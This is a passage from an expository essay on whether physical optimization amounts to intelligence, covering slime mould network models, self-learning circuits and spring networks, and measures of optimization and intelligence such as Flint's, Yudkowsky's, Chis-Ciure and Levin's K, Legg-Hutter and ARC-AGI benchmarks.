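*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell that can spread over several hundred square centimetres. It has no nerves, but a network of pulsing tubes carries fluid through its body. In one of the best-known experiments on intelligence without brains, the mould fills a maze that has food at two exits, then withdraws from the dead ends and keeps a tube along the shortest route between the two food sources.

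Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, analyze the feat using a simpler experiment, in which two tubes, 42 mm and 13 mm long, join two food sources to form a ring. The organism keeps the shorter tube. They start from a 2007 model by Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, which has a fast part and a slow part.

In the fast part, a fixed total flow of fluid enters at one food source, divides between the two arms, and leaves at the other. Each arm carries

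Q = (D / L) × pressure difference,

where L is its length and D its conductance, a measure of how easily fluid passes through it. Conductance rises with the fourth power of the tube's radius. The pressure difference is the same for both arms, so equally thick arms share the flow in the ratio of 42 to 13, with the larger share going to the short arm.

In the slow part, tubes thicken with use and decay without it:

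dD/dt = |Q| − D.

One unit of time is how long the conductance of an unused tube takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The total flow is 1, and both arms start with a conductance of 0.5. If we calculate in steps of half a unit, each conductance moves halfway towards the flow in its arm at each step.

| Step | Conductance, short arm | Conductance, long arm | Short arm's share of flow | Cost |
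|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76% | 47.4 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 85% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 90% | 36.4 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 94% | 33.0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 96% | 30.7 |

The short arm gets more fluid, so it thickens and then gets even more. Eventually it carries all the fluid, and the long arm's conductance then halves about once per unit of time.

The last column is the objective function. It adds the power wasted by friction, LQ²/D for each arm, to the upkeep of the tube, LD for each arm, in convenient units. A thicker tube wastes less power but needs more upkeep. For a given flow Q, the total is smallest when D = Q, where it equals 2LQ and is therefore proportional to length. The total is 84 when all the fluid goes through the long arm, 55 when it is split evenly, and 26 when it all goes through the short arm. Moving any flow to the short arm lowers the total, which is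 why no mixture of the two is best and the long arm disappears.

The tube walls respond to the flow at each place, which lowers this cost even though no part of the network calculates it. The outcome is sensitive to how the walls respond. If tubes thickened in proportion to the square of the flow, the same equations would make the outcome depend on the starting widths, and a long arm would win if it began more than about 1.8 times as wide as the short one. If thickening rose less than proportionally with flow, both arms would survive. The organism finds the shortest path in the model because its growth rule lies between these two. Solé and Pla-Mauri describe the alternatives as trade-offs, since networks with spare loops tolerate damage, while single paths form decisively but are brittle.

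Solé and Pla-Mauri put least action in their title, but they claim it only for the fast part, the flow of fluid through the tubes. At any moment, the fluid divides among the existing tubes in the way that wastes the least power, just as electric current divides between two wires. The tubes change more slowly, in a way that lowers a free energy (the cost in the table), and Solé and Pla-Mauri say that they have no least-action principle for this change. The pruning happens in this slow part, so the slime mould belongs with the ball in syrup rather than with the thrown ball.

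They also discuss an experiment in which two branches grow out from one food source, meet, and join into a loop, after which the whole network withdraws. In the model, a loop with no second food source has no flow, so its tubes decay at the rate the equation gives. The withdrawal therefore doesn't require the organism to perceive that the area is barren, though it looks as if it has. The model leaves out how the branches grew and met.

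### Who posed the problem?

Many lifeless systems find short paths too. Solé and Pla-Mauri list water seeping through porous ground along the route of least resistance, chemical reaction fronts that spread through a maze, droplets that follow a chemical gradient to its source, and marbles that roll on a tilted surface and collect into efficient networks. They conclude that the slime mould's apparent intelligence in such tests is something that appears in an artificial setting, not an "intrinsic cognitive faculty". In their equations, the layout of the tubes and the places where fluid enters and leaves define the problem, and the experimenter fixes both.

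This last point is weaker than it looks, because psychologists also build the mazes they put rats in, and nobody concludes that the rat contributes nothing. A better reason for caution is that the lifeless cases show that success on the ring is poor evidence of cognition, though they don't show that the organism has none. The slime mould also differs from the marbles in a relevant way. It has to feed and maintain its tubes, so an inefficient network wastes resources, whereas a marble loses nothing by taking a longer route.

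Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, would place the slime mould on a continuum of intelligence that includes single cells. They use the looser version of William James's definition, a fixed goal with variable means. One of their examples is the newt's kidney tubule, which in cross-section is normally 8 to 10 cells joined around a channel. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them formed the tubule. When the cells were enormous, a single cell formed the same channel by bending around on itself instead of joining with others.

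The ring is only a weak test of this. If someone cut the short arm early on, all the flow would pass to the long arm, which would thicken, so the model has some ability to work around an obstacle. After twenty units of time, though, the long arm's conductance would be roughly a million times smaller, and the model has no rule for growing a new tube. A living slime mould can explore by sending out new branches, and this exploration is a better place than the pruning to look for evidence of more than settling. The mould also responds to differences between foods, which raises the separate question of choice.

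### Imprints and links

A pruned ring is also a record of where the food was. The review *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) describes a similar theoretical flow network, in which tubes compete for a fixed amount of material and the final layout preserves the position of an applied load.

Matter can easily keep a record, as a bed of clay keeps the print of a shoe. But each point of the clay yields independently, so a second print destroys the first or, at best, blurs with it into an average. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens et al., 2024) contrasts this with materials in which the links between parts yield, such as folded paper, where a crease makes the next fold in the same place easier. Links can record which features occur together, so one set of links can hold several patterns, as the connections of a Hopfield network can.

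Glassy solids, whose particles have no regular order, are one of many such materials. In *Self-organization, Memory and Learning*, Mungan, Clément and colleagues (2025) describe how a glassy solid sheared back and forth eventually settles into a set of internal slips that recur almost reversibly with the same motion. Its response then reflects how its surroundings have been moving it, which they compare to sensing in simple organisms. The 2024 review also covers elastic networks that acquire several stable shapes one after another. These networks can add a new shape without losing the old ones only if their springs are nonlinear, meaning that the force isn't proportional to the stretch.

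In *Self-learning mechanical circuits* (2023), a team built battery-free springs whose stiffness changes with the forces across them. The team also showed in theory that networks of these springs could learn from repeated forces without a teacher.

### A circuit that corrects itself

In coupled learning, a physical network learns a task that a teacher sets, although no part of the network has access to the whole error. In each round, the teacher first applies the inputs and lets the network settle into the free state. The teacher then applies the same inputs and also pushes the output part of the way towards the right answer, which puts the network in the nudged, or clamped, state. Finally, each element adjusts itself slightly based on the difference between its own condition in the two states.

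The smallest example has two resistors in a row between 1 volt and 0 volts, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. If both have a conductance of 1, the output is 0.5 volts. Suppose the right answer is 0.3. In the free state each resistor has 0.5 volts across it. With the output held at 0.3, the upper resistor has 0.7 volts across it and the lower one 0.3. The rule for each resistor is

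change in conductance ∝ (free voltage)² − (clamped voltage)².

For the upper resistor this is 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24, and for the lower one 0.25 − 0.09 = +0.16. If each conductance changes by half its resistor's value, the conductances become 0.88 and 1.08, and the free output falls to 0.45 volts. Another round lowers it to 0.41 volts. The changes stop when the free and clamped states are identical, because the network then produces 0.3 volts without clamping.

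The rule comes from an energy argument. With given inputs, the network settles into the voltages that waste the least power, so holding the output at any other voltage wastes more. In the example, the free state wastes 0.50 units and the clamped state 0.58. Each resistor changes in the direction that reduces this gap, using only its own voltage in each state. These adjustments change the circuit until it settles at the right answer without being held there.

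Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, built such a network from 32 pairs of transistors. They made two copies of the circuit, one free and one clamped. Each pair of matching transistors shares a small capacitor, whose charge controls how well both conduct, and a local circuit adjusts that charge by the rule above. These charges store the result of training. The voltages settle in about a millionth of a second, while learning takes thousandths of a second, so the voltages always stay close to their settled values as the circuit learns.

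Their first test was XOR, where the output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network of ordinary resistors can't do this, however many it has, because its output is always a weighted sum of its inputs. Transistors remove this limit because they conduct differently at different voltages. The circuit trained on the four cases in random order and reached its final state in about five seconds, with an error close to zero. It also learned to fit a curve to eight data points. In both tasks it corrected the average output first, then the straight-line trend, and finally what a straight line can't fit. Dillavou and colleagues report that the circuit tolerates damage, retrains in seconds, and performs a learned task within microseconds.

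Unlike ordinary machine learning, the circuit needs no processor to calculate the corrections. But the teacher still supplies every right answer, and a feedback circuit pushes the output towards it. The teacher also turns learning on and off with a switch that acts on all the elements at once. When learning is off, the circuit is a passive network that settles like any other. The problem belongs to someone else even more clearly than in the slime mould's case. The circuit can take on a new problem, though, while the soap film can do so only if someone moves the pegs.

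### Springs that give way

The most ambitious claim for learning in matter removes the teacher. Buckley and colleagues, a group that includes Richard Watson and Michael Levin, simulated masses joined by springs on a flat surface. As with soap films, the masses settle into an arrangement that is usually not the best, with some springs still stretched and others squeezed. Real springs also creep. If a spring with a natural length of 10 cm stays stretched to 12 cm for a long time, its natural length slowly increases towards 12. With r for the distance between two masses and l for the natural length of the spring joining them, the energy of each spring is

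½ k (r − l)²,

where k is its stiffness. The masses lower the total quickly by changing the distances, and creep lowers it slowly by changing the natural lengths.

In a network of 15 masses, this produced a memory. Before the springs crept, different starting positions led to many resting arrangements. The network then stayed in one arbitrarily chosen arrangement while the springs crept. Afterwards, more than 98 per cent of starting positions led to that arrangement, so creep had made its basin much larger as well as deeper.

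By itself, this only makes the network return to arrangements it has already been in. But the network can do better if something occasionally shakes it and scatters the masses, and if the springs deform so slowly that they yield only a little to each of many resting arrangements. Buckley and colleagues did this with 300 masses, and the network came to settle into better arrangements than any it had reached before the springs deformed.

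The group tested each new arrangement by putting a copy of the original network into it, letting the copy settle with its original springs, and measuring its energy. Low energy in the altered network would not show that an arrangement was good, because springs that have given way are under little stress in almost any familiar arrangement. In 8 of 10 runs, the copy's energy was more than 3 standard deviations below the average for ordinary settling, and the median was 3.4 below. These figures use the logarithm of the energy because its distribution is closer to a bell curve.

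Two effects explain the improvement. First, low-energy arrangements in such networks tend to have large basins, so the network visits them often and its connections adjust to them most. This alone would only make good arrangements more frequent. The second effect leads to arrangements the network has never visited. For example, a Hopfield network of six units can store three patterns in which every unit is on except the first, the second and the third, respectively. Adding up the connections for the three patterns gives each stored pattern an energy of −13. The state with all six units on was never stored, but it has an energy of −15. If the network starts in any of the three patterns, the missing unit switches on. The connections reflect what the patterns have in common, and the state with all units on is an energy minimum because it fits these regularities better than any stored pattern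 does.

This would be an error in a memory, since the network recalls something that never happened, but in a search it may be a discovery. Buckley and colleagues call the process natural induction because it goes from particular cases to a general pattern that those cases don't logically guarantee.

In the first set of simulations, the original problem disappears as the springs creep, and the improvement shows up only with the researchers' copy. A second set avoids this limitation by defining the problem with stiff springs that never creep and adding a dense web of springs, a tenth as stiff, that do. The weak springs steer the masses towards good arrangements and finally exert no force, so the masses rest where the problem springs alone can hold them. Again, 80 per cent of runs ended more than 3 standard deviations below the average. In a version where each variable has only two values,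 which corresponds to a standard NP-hard problem about dividing a network in two, 8 of 10 runs were more than 4 standard deviations better than average.

These figures are good but not extraordinary. If the bell curve held exactly, a network with ordinary springs would do as well as the median run of the first set about once in 3,000 attempts, so an experimenter could match it by repeatedly shaking the network and letting it settle. Four standard deviations corresponds to about one attempt in 30,000. Ordinary settling is also a low standard. A slowly cooling metal does better, because random motion carries the atoms over energy barriers, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge. The results also come from simulations with strong damping, which calculated creep once per resting arrangement to save time.

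### The hundredth dip

If Aaronson had dipped the same pegs a hundred times, the hundredth film would have been no better on average than the first, because the glass, pegs and soap retain nothing useful between attempts. The spring network improves over a hundred attempts because its links change. We can therefore test a system by restarting it on the same problem and seeing whether it does better. This test doesn't depend on how we feel about the word "intelligence".

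Buckley and colleagues apply a standard of this kind to adaptation. They think a definition isn't useful if a ball rolling down a hill satisfies it, and they require a system to do better than local settling and to improve with experience. Levin, who elsewhere finds a minimal goal-directedness throughout physics, coauthored the paper. The two positions are compatible, since adaptation may require more than goal-directedness does, but the stricter one is much easier to test.

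Keeping a trace of past events is not enough to count as learning. Clay keeps one, and so does the 15-mass network, which only returns to an arbitrary arrangement. The trace has to improve later attempts, so it must carry over to states the system has not yet been in. Natural induction achieves this because its problems consist of relations between pairs of masses, and the springs record relations of the same form. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct problems on which the method fails. It also fails if the shaking is so frequent that the network is rarely at rest, or so rare that the springs yield fully to the first arrangement the network settles into.

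The improvement is also narrow because every disturbance restarts the same problem. The simulations show a network getting better at one puzzle, and by the end it reaches only a handful of arrangements. Someone who has solved many jigsaws is usually quicker with a new one, but these simulations do not show whether springs that have yielded to one problem would help with a different but related one. Evidence that they do would make the comparison with intelligence much stronger.

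*Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) argues that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems could adapt by natural induction, without natural selection, because they have links that give way under stress and they are occasionally disturbed. Selection might then sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction had found. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* goes further and includes natural induction in a continuum of cognition that covers all life. But Watson and colleagues say that meeting the basic conditions gives a system only the potential to adapt this way. To show that an ecosystem does so, researchers would have to identify the links that give way and show that, after repeated disturbances, the ecosystem settles into better states than before, by a measure chosen in advance.

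## How is optimization measured, and does enough of it amount to intelligence?

To call a ball slightly intelligent and a person very intelligent, we need a scale that covers both. Some scales that researchers have proposed measure only optimization, so a high score doesn't establish intelligence without further argument. Others also require a system to cope with many kinds of problem, or to learn. But before measuring how much a system optimizes, we need to know whether it optimizes at all.

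### From a large basin to a small target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a large basin to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the program's current guess while it is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Similarly, if somebody knocks down a few walls at night, a building crew rebuilds them the next day.

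Flint's code lowers (x² − 2)² in steps of 0.001 times the slope. He writes that the first guess can be any number, but this isn't quite true. A negative guess can lead to −1.414, where the function is equally low, and from a guess of 30, the successive values swing more and more widely and never settle. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that every basin, meaning the set of starting points that lead to the target, has an edge.

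A ball in a valley fits the definition. It can start anywhere on the slopes and still reach the target set, which contains only the low points, even if it is pushed on the way down, as long as it stays in the valley. In such a simple system, a push only gives the ball a new starting point, so the condition about disturbances adds little to the requirement of a large basin. A tree also fits. People can move the soil around, cut off branches or even fell the tree at the base, and it will sprout again and grow towards the largest size that its soil and biology allow, though not into the same shape.

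A satellite doesn't fit, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. This conflicts with Flint's later use of a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. A pendulum clock would be a better example, since it returns to its usual swing after a push.

Flint also excludes billiard balls rolling around a table, because moving one of them changes where they all stop. This exclusion is less secure, because the target set could be defined as every state in which all the balls are at rest. The balls reach that set from any start and after any push, and it contains only a tiny fraction of their possible states. Flint accepts a large target set for the tree, whose branches can end up in countless arrangements. To exclude the billiard table, he has to say that only the balls' positions matter, but his definition includes no rule for deciding which features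 of a state matter.

The target has to be small compared with the basin. For this reason, Flint doesn't count the whole universe as an optimizing system, even though it is heading towards disorder. Nearly all of its possible states are about as disordered as they can be, so the target takes up almost the entire basin.

The same condition deals with a puzzle Daniel Filan raised in 2018 in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A cap keeps the water in a bottle within a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy, so some definitions would make the cap an optimizer, which seems absurd. In Flint's terms, the water starts in the target set and stays there, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

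Filan drew a different lesson in a later review of his own post, where he wrote that it expresses the view that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". If he is right, we can find out whether a system is an agent only by looking at how it works, not by scoring its results.

### A robot in the valley

Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. Duality is the extent to which we can separate a part that does the optimizing from a part it acts on. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as robust.

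Suppose a robot in the valley has to get the ball to the bottom, and someone builds a fence halfway down. A ball by itself would stop at the fence, as William James's iron filings stop at the card, but the robot lifts it over. The robot makes the system more robust to changes in the valley but also fragile in a new way. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable the robot, while almost no change that small could keep a lone ball from reaching the bottom.

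The system with the robot is highly dual, since the robot is clearly the part that acts on the ball, while the tree is at the other extreme. Flint considers whether natural selection or DNA could be the part of the tree that optimizes, and rejects both. Natural selection produced the seed but doesn't drive this particular tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that supply it. Flint gives a similar answer to another of Filan's puzzles, about whether a man's liver is an optimizer for money, given that he would earn none without it. The man and the economy together form an optimizing system, but it doesn't follow that some organ in him is the optimizer.

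The robot is also easy to retarget. If someone reverses a sign in its code, it may carry the ball to the highest point of the valley just as reliably. To change where a ball rolls on its own, someone has to reshape the valley by digging. The tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

Flint describes a continuous series of systems between the ball and the robot, with robustness increasing along the way. This supports the idea that the ball has a low degree of optimization and the robot a higher one, but it doesn't show that optimization is intelligence. An ordinary thermostat does well on all three properties. It keeps a room at 20°C when somebody opens a window, we can easily tell the heating from the room, and a slight turn of the dial changes the target. Yet few people would call it more intelligent than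 other simple devices. Flint also classes a network that recognizes faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system, because it computes its answer in a single pass. If the network is rightly called AI, a system can have some intelligence without optimizing when it is used.

### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by the smallness of the target that a process hits. We rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best and let p be the chance that, without any optimization, the outcome would have been at least as good as the actual one. Then

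optimization power = log₂(1/p) bits.

Each additional bit means the process hit a target half the size. Suppose we divide the valley into 1,024 cells of equal size, all at different heights, and that without optimization the ball would be equally likely to stop in any of them. If it stops in the lowest cell, p is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If it stops in the second-lowest, the score is 9 bits. Someone who knows the code of a three-digit combination lock and opens it on the first try scores 9.97 bits, almost the same as the ball in the lowest cell.

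Even outcomes that nothing has optimized get a positive score. A cell picked at random from the 1,024 scores 1.4 bits on average. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, notes the related oddity that a middling outcome scores one bit, and expects the useful quantity to be the gain in score from one state to another. A ball that moves from the middle-ranked cell to the lowest gains 9 bits.

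The score also depends on how we divide up the valley. If we cut every cell into 1,024 smaller ones, a ball that stops in the lowest small cell scores 20 bits, even though it moves exactly as before.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline includes our knowledge that the ball is in a valley and that balls roll downhill, p is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. Altair illustrates the point with simple probes that land on a foggy planet. Observers who can't see the surface are surprised that the probes travel a long way after landing and end up in clusters, but they would expect this if they knew that the planet has craters.

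For the lock, the baseline is what would happen if someone without the code turned the dials. It is harder to say what the ball would do "without optimization", because only the slope and gravity move it. Removing them would leave a stationary ball rather than an unoptimized version of the same process.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this difficulty. If a coin always comes up heads, he writes, we don't need to say that it wants to, since we can simply say that it always comes up heads. Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict where a process will end but not the steps it will take. We can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, for instance, without being able to predict the moves. We can calculate the steps of the ball, so by this standard we gain nothing by calling it an optimizer. (The standard depends on what the observer can predict, and whether goals depend on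 observers too is a later question.)

The ranking of outcomes also has to be independent of what happened. Otherwise we could declare any outcome the best possible one, and everything would be a powerful optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, lists this among the difficult cases for a definition and reports that no formal definition has won general acceptance. Most attempts count every system with an attractor as an optimizer, however simple. The group accepts this consequence and adds that the more interesting optimizers are agents. Altair likewise treats optimization as weaker than agency and counts a ball rolling into a basin as an optimizer. Neither source infers that the ball has a small amount of agency.

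One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more ability than climbing a single hill, although both score the same if the spaces are the same size. Yudkowsky replied that this was about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Another reader objected that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. For example, someone who tries cells of the valley at random and keeps the best one has a 63 per cent chance of scoring all 10 bits within 1,024 attempts.

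Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so bits alone don't measure it. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarizes his next essay, he measures efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. Natural selection has produced remarkable designs, but he rates its intelligence at zero because it needs millions of real experiments. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither can do the other's work, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

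Requiring breadth excludes the ball, because all it can do is reach a low place that a slope leads to. Requiring only efficiency would not exclude it. The ball uses no memory or computation, and the only energy it uses is what it gained when something lifted it, so dividing by its resources would give it a very high score. Dividing by earlier optimization would lower that score if a potter shaped the bowl, but not if the ball rolls down a natural valley.

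### How much better than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin base their measure of intelligence on efficiency. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the constraints on those moves, an evaluation of the states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the system can take into account. Search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(average cost of a random search / average cost of the system's own search).

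A system with K = 0 does no better than chance, and each additional unit of K means its search is ten times more efficient. Random search is the baseline because it doesn't presuppose that only brains, or only certain animals, can be intelligent.

One of their two examples is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards the source of a chemical signal 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. They estimate how long a randomly wandering cell would take by dividing the square of the distance by D, a coefficient that measures how fast such cells spread out. The result is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than chance and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. They mention another common formula, the square of the distance divided by 2D, which halves the speed advantage to between 75 and 100 times.

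The 100-second figure looks too low by the paper's own numbers. In the paper, the cell pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moves the cell forward by about 3 micrometres, the journey takes over 8 minutes, and the gain under the first formula falls to between 30 and 40.

The other example is a flatworm that regrows its head. A solution of barium chloride destroys the heads of most of these worms within three days, but worms that stay in it grow new, barium-tolerant heads by day 37. In the new heads, about 2,700 gene transcripts are at higher or lower levels than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten out of 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 2 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. Comparing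 that with the worms' 37 days gives K ≈ 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider this a very conservative estimate, since the right answer could easily involve more genes. But it also assumes a random search that gets no feedback until all ten genes are right at once. If each correct change helped a little on its own, the cells could try one gene at a time and keep whatever helped. That would take about 2,700 trials, and 100,000 cells can make more than that in a single round. The worm may also have evolved a general response to poisoning that happens to work against barium, in which case it hardly had to search. The figure of 21 therefore mostly measures how hard the problem would be for a random search without feedback.

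### A ball that matches an amoeba

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K only for these two organisms, but the formula is not restricted to living things. The calculations below for a ball and a drifting molecule are not theirs.

A ball rolls down a channel from cell 0 to cell 100, one cell per step, so it arrives after 100 steps. A random walker starts in the same place and moves one cell forwards or backwards with equal probability, except that at cell 0 there is a wall behind it and it can only go forwards. Let T(k) be the average number of steps that the walker still needs from cell k. After one step it is at k − 1 or k + 1, so

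T(k) = 1 + ½T(k − 1) + ½T(k + 1).

At the wall, T(0) = 1 + T(1), and at the end, T(100) = 0. The solution is T(k) = 100² − k², so the walker needs 10,000 steps on average to get from the wall to the end. The ball is 100 times faster, so K = 2. The walker's time corresponds to the formula with 2D, so we should compare the ball's 100 with the amoeba's 75 to 100, and the ball does at least as well.

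| Case | Random search | Actual journey | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba, 100 micrometres | 15,000–20,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.2–2.3 |
| Ball, 100 cells | 10,000 steps | 100 steps | 2 |
| Ball, 1,000 cells | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 3 |
| Molecule in a stream, 1 metre | 10⁹ seconds | 1 second | 9 |
| Flatworm, barium tolerance | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds | 21 |

The same ball has a higher K in a channel ten times as long. The amoeba's score also depends on distance, because doubling the distance quadruples the time the random search takes but only doubles the time of the directed journey. The effect can be extreme. A small molecule needs about 30 years to diffuse one metre in still water, but a stream can carry it that far in a second.

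Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that these figures neither refute the measure nor show that the ball has some intelligence, because they require the random walker to face exactly the same problem as the agent, with the same constraints and costs. A walker in the ball's channel would also be subject to gravity and would roll down as fast as the ball, so K would be 0. This is a good reply, but it relies on a distinction that the formula doesn't make. Before we can calculate K, we have to treat gravity as part of the ball's problem and the amoeba's chemical sensing as part of the amoeba.

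Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, makes a similar correction in a measure based on useful work per unit of information processed. The measure subtracts what would have happened if the agent had been a passive object, so a robot gets no credit for standing by while a ball rolls down on its own. The score depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and Fagan proposes using the smallest boundary that maximizes the score.

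Someone who believes in primitive intelligence and accepts the ball's score would also have to accept that a molecule in a stream is far more intelligent than an amoeba, and that we could make a ball more intelligent by lengthening its channel. Such a scale is useless for ranking minds, so the ball's score of 2 doesn't support the claim that it has a little intelligence. K can still be useful for comparing systems that we have other reasons to regard as searching, if the distances and baselines match.

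Chis-Ciure and Levin also define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles, and obstacles change the result. Suppose a low ridge lies between cells 50 and 51, and the walker can cross it as easily as any other boundary. The walker still needs 10,000 steps on average, but the ball never arrives, so its average number of steps is infinite and it does infinitely worse than chance. Its average over a hundred channels is also infinite, even if only one of them has a ridge.

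### Many problems, and new ones

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that averages over problems in this way. In their set-up, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its score V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) V(π, μ),

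where π is the agent's rule for acting, the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so to do well overall it has to learn from what it observes.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25, while a generalist that earns 70 per cent of the reward in all three scores 0.28.

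If we treat the ball as an agent that always moves downhill, its score isn't zero, because downhill is the right direction in some environments. That alone doesn't show a low degree of intelligence, because a rule that outputs the same action whatever it observes, as a stopped clock does, also earns reward in some environments. For that, the ball would at least have to score higher than rules that ignore their observations.

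Legg and Hutter's measure also has a baseline problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a very short word for "valley", environments that suit the ball would get a large weight. Nobody can calculate the exact score, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that even skill at many tasks is not intelligence, because programmers can build skill into a system and enough practice can produce it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. This depends on the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, a ball and a soap film score zero, while the spring networks of Buckley and colleagues would score slightly higher, though only for a single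 problem.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test systems on puzzles meant to be new to them. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the system enters an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to explore, form a model that predicts what will happen, identify a goal with few rewards to guide it, and plan how to reach that goal.

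ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only notes that the model selects, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long exchanges so that the model can reuse earlier work. The score therefore measures the model and its memory arrangements together. Flint similarly recommends looking at whole systems rather than searching for the one part that optimizes.

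Several models have since reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. Skill at one kind of puzzle may not carry over to another. In the same table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

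The high scores are good evidence that the leading models can work out an unfamiliar task while doing it, which no ball, soap film or thermostat can do. The scores don't directly measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, because that also depends on the knowledge and practice a system starts with, and these models have already been trained on enormous amounts of text.

This training is itself optimization, and it did produce the ability to succeed at new tasks, which is what the tests measure. One could therefore argue that enough optimization did amount to intelligence. But we could not have inferred that ability from the number of bits by which training reduced the errors. A process can achieve an equally improbable reduction in errors by fitting a network to a list of random telephone numbers, and the network would then be good at nothing else.

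### Is it still the same word?

Fred Adams is one of two philosophers who have objected to the way Levin and others extend the vocabulary of cognition to cells and tissues. His complaint about equivocation, mentioned earlier, rests on a demanding idea of cognition. As Chis-Ciure and Levin report it, a cognitive system has to represent things under particular aspects, as when someone believes that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is. It must also be able to represent things falsely. A system can have a high K without any of this. For example, a ball that stops in the shallower of two dips has no false belief about where the bottom is.

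Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms do have such representations, in a basic form. A pattern of voltages across a worm's body determines how many heads it will grow if cut. Experimenters changed this pattern in one-headed worms, and the worms still looked normal. When the experimenters cut them, though, the fragments grew two heads, and they did so again in later rounds of cutting. The pattern therefore relates to a body the worm might have in future rather than the one it has now.

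The experiments show that the worm stores a target and that researchers can rewrite it. A thermostat also has a target that can be changed, since its dial can be set to 20°C in a room at 15°C, but the ball has none. The experiments don't show that the worm represents heads under one aspect rather than another, so they don't show that it meets Adams's full standard.

Carrie Figdor argues that cognitive functions evolve together with the structures that carry them out, so we can't assign the same function to unrelated organisms just because something in each plays a similar role. Bats and butterflies both fly, but their wings evolved separately and work differently. On this view, the ball can't be assigned a cognitive function at all, because it has no evolutionary history. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that calculating K requires measuring a particular organism's constraints, costs and time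 limits, which ties the result to that organism's biology.

More broadly, they defend the extended vocabulary as fruitful. They treat statements about a system's cognition as claims about which methods work on it, and they would judge those claims by the predictions, control and discoveries that result. They accept that words can be broadened until they mean nothing, but they think that requiring every system to meet criteria scientists developed for animals with brains begs the question. They also acknowledge a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms, including the slime mould, have clear limitations and that some results have not been replicated.

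Fruitfulness is a good reason to use a description, but it is weaker evidence that the description is literally true. Johann Bernoulli's comparison of a falling body to a ray of light was fruitful even though a falling body is not light. The criterion is more useful for ruling cases out. Describing a ball as slightly intelligent, for example, doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the slope. By contrast, describing a flatworm as storing a target gives us a reason to try changing the target while leaving the visible anatomy alone, and that experiment worked.

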